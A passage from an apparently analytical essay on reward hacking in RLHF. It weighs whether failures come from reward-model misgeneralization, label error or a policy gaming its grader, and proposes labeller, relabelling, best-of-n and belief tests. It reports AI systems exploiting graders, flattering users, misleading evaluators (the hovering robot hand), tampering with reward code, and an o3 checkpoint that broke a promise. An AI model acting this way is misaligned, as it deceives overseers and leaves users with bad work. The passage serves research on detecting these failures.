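| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

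All of the repairs reduced all three failures, even though the KL penalty acts on the policy and the others, including the ensemble, act on the reward. Someone who had tried only one repair could have blamed either the policy or the reward model, depending on which repair they tried.

The auditor reveals more, because it shows that the reward model's activations contained a distinction that its final score barely reflected. Among answers scored above 0.85, genuine ones averaged 0.91 and exploits 0.89. The auditor gave the genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine, and the exploits 0.21. However, it relied on outside information, since the researchers had checked its examples of good answers against the real results of each task.

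Beigi and colleagues say the auditor works better than retraining because a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around. But they also freeze the auditor during the main training, so this can't be the whole explanation. They acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need a different remedy.

### Results that separate the explanations

It is more informative to compare the intended reward at the same KL divergence. A repair that only limits how far the policy moves should leave it somewhere on the old overoptimization curve, as the KL penalty did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A repair that removes errors from the score should raise the curve. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, ensembles with varied pretraining raised it, giving a higher evaluation score at a given divergence. The optimizer and penalty have to stay the same, because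 a different penalty can also raise the curve by keeping the policy away from an error that remains in the reward model.

Best-of-n sampling is a useful check because it holds the policy fixed. If a new reward model prevents the decline under best-of-n sampling, the old model's errors were sufficient to cause it. If the new model then fails in reinforcement learning, the policy may have learned to exploit it, or may just have moved further from its starting point. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n sampling reached a KL divergence of about 8, while some reinforcement learning runs exceeded 150.

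Failed repairs can narrow down the cause further. If an ensemble fails even though its members agree, random differences between training runs can't be the main cause. Labeling the policy's new outputs should then help if the old data lacked such outputs, but not if evaluators misjudge them, as they did with the robot hand before the depth cue was added. Re-rendering the drawer images worked without any new labels.

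Misbehaviour that spreads beyond the faulty reward points to a change in the policy. Beigi and colleagues trained a hacker only on code tests, and its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. An error in how the reward model scores flattering answers can't explain this increase, because training never used those scores. The hacker may have learned a general habit of producing whatever seems likely to win approval, or it may have begun to choose answers by predicting what a grader would reward. Correcting the reward model afterwards would not remove either tendency without further training.

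## Deciding where the fault lies

Two researchers can agree on every measurement from an overoptimization experiment and still disagree about whether the policy gamed the reward model or the reward model misgeneralized. The disagreement is partly about words, because a reward model has two roles in RLHF and each standard definition fits only one of them.

### One network in two roles

Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is the scoring function they use, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the trained system does. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralization comes from a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

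Only the reward model scores the policy's outputs during training, so it serves as the policy's design objective. An error in the reward model is then a flaw in the specification, and a policy that gets higher reward by exploiting the error is gaming its specification. But the designers also trained the reward model, and its own design objective is to predict the labels. It can do this well on its training data and badly elsewhere. This fits Shah and colleagues' general account of misgeneralization, in which two settings of a network's weights do equally well on the training data but differ on new inputs, and training happens to produce the wrong one.

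A single failure can accurately be described as both reward model misgeneralization and policy gaming. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden reward hacking, calls it a direct failure when a reward model learns to reward features such as text style or answer length, and then describes the policy as catering to those features.

Goal misgeneralization doesn't cover this case, because it requires correct feedback during training. A policy that got a high score for a bad answer received incorrect feedback, even if every human label was right. It doesn't matter that the policy caused the change in the reward model's inputs, since goal misgeneralization can also occur in an unfamiliar situation that the agent created itself. In one such case, an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent was correctly rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer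 were left. It became good at chopping, destroyed nearly all the trees and went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to chop sustainably.

Whether a faulty reward model counts as a flawed specification or as goal misgeneralization depends on whether it is outside the policy or part of it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a learned model of its environment and a learned reward model. If that reward model is systematically biased, a better model of the environment makes the policy plan more competently towards the wrong goal, which the paper counts as goal misgeneralization.

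People also disagree because designers rarely say exactly what their design objective is. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes changes to software. Programmers compare the changes and merge the good ones, and their comparisons train a reward model. The system ends up pursuing clicks on the "merge" button, eventually by bribing people. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization because the intended goal was useful software. But if the design objective was the probability that a programmer clicks the button, the system pursued that objective and the specification was wrong. Nobody needed to choose between these two objectives as long as programmers merged only useful changes.

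*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one, meaning that several goals fit the training data. It also gives an example that combines both problems, in which systems that had learned to get reward by flattering users occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward. A learned reward combines them differently. The human comparisons underspecify the reward, and the reward function that training picks then becomes an incorrect specification for the policy.

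The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "goal misspecification" for an imperfect proxy. In its example, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. The fault there was in the evaluators' judgments, but a reward model that extrapolated badly from sound judgments would also be an imperfect proxy, so the term doesn't distinguish between these two faults.

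A formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, avoids choosing a culprit. Let J_R(π) be the average total reward of policy π under reward function R. Two reward functions R and R′ are *hackable* relative to a set of policies and an environment if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π)

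In other words, the two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The invented numbers for the robot hand meet this condition, because attempting a grasp has the higher true return and hovering has the higher apparent return. Exchanging R and R′ leaves the definition unchanged, so it doesn't specify which is the intended reward. If attempting a grasp and hovering are the only two policies, either correcting the learned reward or ruling out hovering would end the hackability.

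### Three ways to sort the errors

Researchers have also sorted failures of learned rewards by their source. Ibarz and colleagues listed four possible causes of poor performance in their Atari experiments. The reward model could fail to fit its data, or the agent could fail to maximize the learned reward. When people supplied the labels, they could also mislabel clips or want something other than a high game score.

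Ibarz and colleagues separated these causes by experiment. They compared the learned reward with the game score, which ruled out a poor fit in most games. They then compared reward models trained on human labels with others trained on a program's labels, and added errors to the program's labels to measure the effect of mislabelling alone. Human labels failed in Montezuma's Revenge because people penalized the character's death, which the game score does not, and because the reward model was very sensitive to wrong labels.

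None of the four causes fits the collapse that Ibarz and colleagues observed with frozen reward models, and they discussed it separately, as reward hacking. The reward models fitted their data, the labels almost certainly came from the program, and the new agents were very good at maximizing the learned reward. But the reward models incorrectly scored behaviour that the data did not contain. The comparison with the game score could not reveal this, because it used the behaviour of an agent that had already trained successfully.

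*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists five challenges: the amount of feedback, its distribution, reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes during training, and a "reward-result gap" between the learned reward and the reward the agent seems to be pursuing, judging by its behaviour. The paper discusses distribution shift under the distribution of feedback, but it reproduces a graph of the frozen Atari failure under reward hacking, with a caption about gaming the reward model. The graph would have suited either heading.

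They also wrote that improving the reward model can in principle solve reward gaming, even though the name refers to the agent's behavior. They used a separate term, reward tampering, for when an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward, for instance by changing the code. A more accurate reward model may not prevent this, and developers may need more secure software and hardware.

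Casper and colleagues sorted RLHF's problems by the stage at which they arise. They placed both misgeneralization and reward hacking under the reward model, and reserved the policy category for failures that can occur even when the learned reward is accurate. Another category covers problems with training the reward model and policy together. A reward model trained only on old data is likely to misgeneralize. If labels are instead collected on the policy's new outputs, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the data and those it underrates disappear. Its errors can then become hard to correct because the policy no longer produces alternatives.

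| Failure | Ibarz and colleagues | Leike and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators approve of bad behaviour | Mislabelling | Reward gaming | Human feedback |
| The reward model fits its labels but misjudges new behaviour | No category | Feedback distribution or reward gaming | Reward model or joint training |
| The policy behaves badly although the reward is right | Failure to maximize the reward | Reward-result gap | Policy |

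The robot hand fits two categories in even the most detailed of these schemes. Casper and colleagues list it under partial observability, which they consider tractable within RLHF. It also fits their category for policies that mislead their evaluators, which they consider a fundamental limitation. OpenAI solved the problem by adding white lines, without replacing RLHF, which supports classifying this case as tractable.

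*Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay on classifying alignment failures, proposes asking whether the primary cause of the misbehaviour was incorrect training rewards or inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a learning algorithm to one solution when several fit the data. With a learned reward, the answer depends on how far back one traces the causes. Incorrect rewards caused the policy's behaviour, but the reward model's inductive biases may have caused the incorrect rewards. Asking what would have happened if one thing had been different gives more definite answers, and four such tests separate most of the explanations.

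### Would the labellers reject the behaviour?

The labeller test comes from Shah and colleagues' discussion of InstructGPT. InstructGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested taking small items from a quiet part of the store, switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

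The model's advice on stealing looks like goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues speculate that training contained few harmful questions, so a model that gave informative answers to every question would have earned the same reward as one that gave them only to harmless questions. However, OpenAI had told its labellers during training to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. If the labellers would have preferred the advice on stealing, the feedback itself favoured the behaviour, and the model did not misgeneralize. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, makes the same point about labellers who have an incentive to reward whatever seems more helpful.

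If a reward model gives bad behaviour a high score and the labellers reject that behaviour, the reward model has probably misgeneralized. If the labellers approve of it, the labels are probably wrong. If the reward model gave the behaviour low scores throughout training but the policy does it anyway in a new situation, the policy has misgeneralized.

The result depends on how the labellers see the behaviour and what they compare it with. They need the same view, instructions and time as the original labellers, because the reward model learned to predict judgments made under those conditions. Judgments made with a better view would instead show what the designers intended, so a behaviour that labellers accept in the original view and reject in a better one points to label error. The comparison matters because a hovering hand would beat a visible miss but at best tie with a real grasp that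 looks identical.

The test is inconclusive when labellers disagree. One of InstructGPT's developers told Shah and colleagues that the rewards for informative answers to harmful questions were probably noisy, with some labellers preferring such answers and others rejecting them. Shah and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether the model had misgeneralized.

Counting labellers' votes only partly settles where the fault lies. Suppose 55% of labellers prefer the advice on stealing to a polite refusal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an accurate reward model would score the advice higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the actual gap is 2, the reward model predicts that 88% of labellers prefer the advice, so it has exaggerated a narrow majority. But the votes can't show whether the 55% mislabelled the pair, because that depends on what the designers wanted, and their instructions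 may not have covered the case.

### Relabelling, best-of-n and beliefs

The relabelling test is to collect fresh labels on the policy's current behaviour and see whether they remove the problem. If they do, the evaluators could recognize the bad behaviour, and the reward model could learn to recognize it from their labels. This rules out an illusion shared by every evaluator.

If online feedback fixes overoptimization, that doesn't show exactly what caused it. Leike and colleagues recommended online feedback for three of their five challenges, including feedback distribution and reward hacking. New labels can correct errors that the policy encountered only after it changed, as well as errors that were common before training. If online feedback fails, the cause is also unclear, because the evaluators may still be mistaken, the reward model may not have learned from the new labels, or the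 policy may have stopped producing good alternatives.

The best-of-n test is to select the initial policy's highest-scoring outputs and see whether they show the bad behaviour, as they did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If they do, the policy didn't have to learn anything to produce it, unless the initial policy was already aiming at graders, in which case best-of-n would select its exploits.

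If the behaviour doesn't appear, the sample may have been too small. An output with an initial probability of one in a million has only about a 6% chance of appearing among 60,000 samples, the largest number that Gao and colleagues drew. A 50% chance would require about 693,000 samples. Reinforcement learning can reach such an output gradually, by first making similar outputs more common, so a negative result doesn't show that the policy had learned how the reward model scores outputs.

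The belief test checks for gaming in the strong sense, meaning behaviour that changes with the policy's beliefs about the grader. Unchanged behaviour doesn't rule out such gaming, because a model may be able to recite a new belief without using it. On some tasks, Højmark and colleagues' models rarely recalled what they had learned from the documents.

These tests examine different parts of the process, so a policy can pass or fail them in almost any combination. For example, fresh labels could stop a strongly gaming policy from using an exploit simply because the exploit no longer earns reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may only change a model's beliefs about what earns reward in that setting, and not its underlying preferences.

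### Applying the tests

The table gives the result of each test for five cases. "Unknown" means that nobody has reported a suitable experiment.

| Case | Labellers would reject it | Fresh labels remove it | Appears under best-of-n | Changes with beliefs about the grader | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Probably not, in the flat picture | Probably not, without a depth cue | Unknown | Unknown | Label error |
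| Frozen Atari reward models | Yes, judging by game score | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Reward model misgeneralization on a new agent's behaviour |
| Gao and colleagues' proxies | Yes, judging by the gold model | Largely, in Wolf and colleagues' similar experiment | Yes | Unknown | Reward model misgeneralization and selection |
| Wrong drawer | Yes, by the rule behind the training labels | Unknown for Robometer | Unknown, but selection among a frozen policy's movements produced it | Unknown | Reward model misgeneralization already present before training |
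| Late o3 checkpoint that broke its promise | Does not apply | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, 87% against 9% | Gaming in the strong sense |

The labeller test doesn't apply to o3 because the grader's preferences existed only in synthetic documents, and nobody's labels had produced them.

Luo and colleagues ran something close to a relabelling test for the wrong-drawer failure. They trained a separate classifier on the simulator's record of which attempts had succeeded, and used it as the reward for one of their starting policies. Success rose without an increase in wrong-drawer failures. This shows that outcome labels contain enough information to avoid the problem, but not that Robometer would have learned the distinction from them.

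A belief test would be much more informative for a large language model trained against a reward model than for the Atari agents, because the language model may know a good deal about how developers grade it. The Atari agents learned from screen images in which Ibarz and colleagues had covered the score with a black background, and nothing suggests that the agents represented a grader at all. No case in the table combines a reward model learned from human judgments with evidence that the policy deliberately pursued the reward model's score.

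### The hand and a few ambiguous labels

Label error is the most likely explanation for the robot hand's behavior, but reward model misgeneralization is a serious alternative. Early in training, the hand may sometimes have passed in front of the object while reaching for it. Evaluators could reasonably have preferred those clips to clips of the arm waving elsewhere, or rated an unclear pair as equal. If the reward model learned from these few labels that a hand overlapping the object is good, it could have given its highest scores to hovering. Evaluators might have rejected a complete hover if they had seen one, in which case the reward model misgeneralized.

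OpenAI's account is evidence of label error, because OpenAI reports that the hand appeared to the evaluators to be grasping. The published training method is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Under that method, evaluators would probably have seen some clips of hovering, and if they had recognized the failure, their labels should have corrected the reward model.

If the white lines could have helped only the evaluators, their success would be strong evidence of label error, because evaluators who already recognized hovering would have had little use for the lines. But if the reward model also received images, the lines' success fits either explanation.

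The evidence makes label error more probable, though not certain. The reward model must have generalized in either case, because no set of labels can cover every position of a hand. The dispute is about whether it generalized from mistaken approvals or sound ones. OpenAI could have settled this at the time by showing new evaluators the hovering clips without the lines, each next to a visible miss. If most had preferred the hover, the labels would have been at fault.

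### Can fault be divided?

One could object that it makes no sense to look for the fault in one place. Harm requires both a wrong score and an optimizer that acts on it, which the covariance formula for the change in average error also implies.

The objection is right that the harm can't be divided into meaningful shares. Suppose error and selection together cause 10 points of harm, and either alone causes none. Removing the error prevents 10 points, and so does removing the selection, so the two amounts add up to twice the harm that occurred. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives shares that add up to 10 by averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Whichever factor is added second contributes all 10 points, so each gets a share of 5. But the rule gives the same even split in every case with this pattern, whether the error came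 from an optical illusion or from a reward model that confuses two drawers.

Which change would have prevented the harm is a separate question, and the answer depends on the case and on what else the change would have prevented. In the drawer experiments, not training at all would have kept wrong-drawer failures from increasing, but it would also have kept successes from increasing. Luo and colleagues found that gentler optimization only slowed the problem, because wrong-drawer failures increased with KL divergence at every checkpoint they measured.

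Policies trained with rewards that lacked this flaw moved about as far from the initial policy without a comparable increase in wrong-drawer failures. Changing the reward prevented the harm and kept the benefit, which is a good practical reason to place the fault in the reward. But the change has to be the right one. Luo and colleagues also subtracted Robometer's score for an instruction naming the wrong drawer from its score for the real instruction, and the difference ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes.

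A better view of the robot hand would have prevented the harm, but more labels from the old view probably would not have. If a policy deliberately looks for errors in its grader, correcting one error prevents only that exploit, and the policy will keep looking for others. Developers would also have to change what the policy has learned to pursue.

Sometimes correcting a single error in the reward model is not enough. If the model overrates both long answers and answers with lists, a policy that can no longer gain from length may use lists instead. Because either error alone can sustain a high score, the user would still get bad answers if developers corrected only one. Developers who tested one correction at a time would then wrongly conclude that neither error was at fault, so they have to correct both together to see the effect.

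### Causes and responsibility

Whether the cause lies in the reward model or the policy is a separate question from who is responsible for it. People chose the camera angle, the instructions to evaluators, the training data and the amount of optimization. The component that needs to change may also have worked as designed. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a developer of reinforcement learning algorithms can see a newly found loophole as a good sign, because it shows how well the algorithm pursues the objective it is given. The same behaviour is a failure for someone who wants the task done.

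Label errors show most clearly that causing a fault differs from being responsible for it. If InstructGPT's labellers preferred a response that gave advice on stealing, they would be following instructions that put helpfulness first, and most of the responsibility would belong to whoever wrote those instructions. Casper and colleagues note that companies often pay evaluators per example, which gives evaluators a reason to cut corners. A careless label may therefore result from a payment scheme that the evaluators did not choose.

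Responsibility also depends on what designers could have foreseen and how much it would have cost them to check. In 2017, OpenAI found the hovering hand while testing a new method, then fixed the problem and published it. A year later, Leike and colleagues described reward gaming as possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling, so developers have since had ample warning. They also now have cheaper ways to look for it. Luo and colleagues' check costs far less than a training run, and where no simulator can supply the outcome labels, a person can watch the videos. Developers who skip such a check therefore have less excuse than OpenAI had.

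Developers remain responsible even when there is evidence of strong gaming by the policy, because they choose the training that rewards it for pursuing a grader's approval and decide whether to use the resulting model. Once they know a model behaves this way, they can expect it to look for mistakes in the next grader too, so they have more reason to test that grader before training begins.
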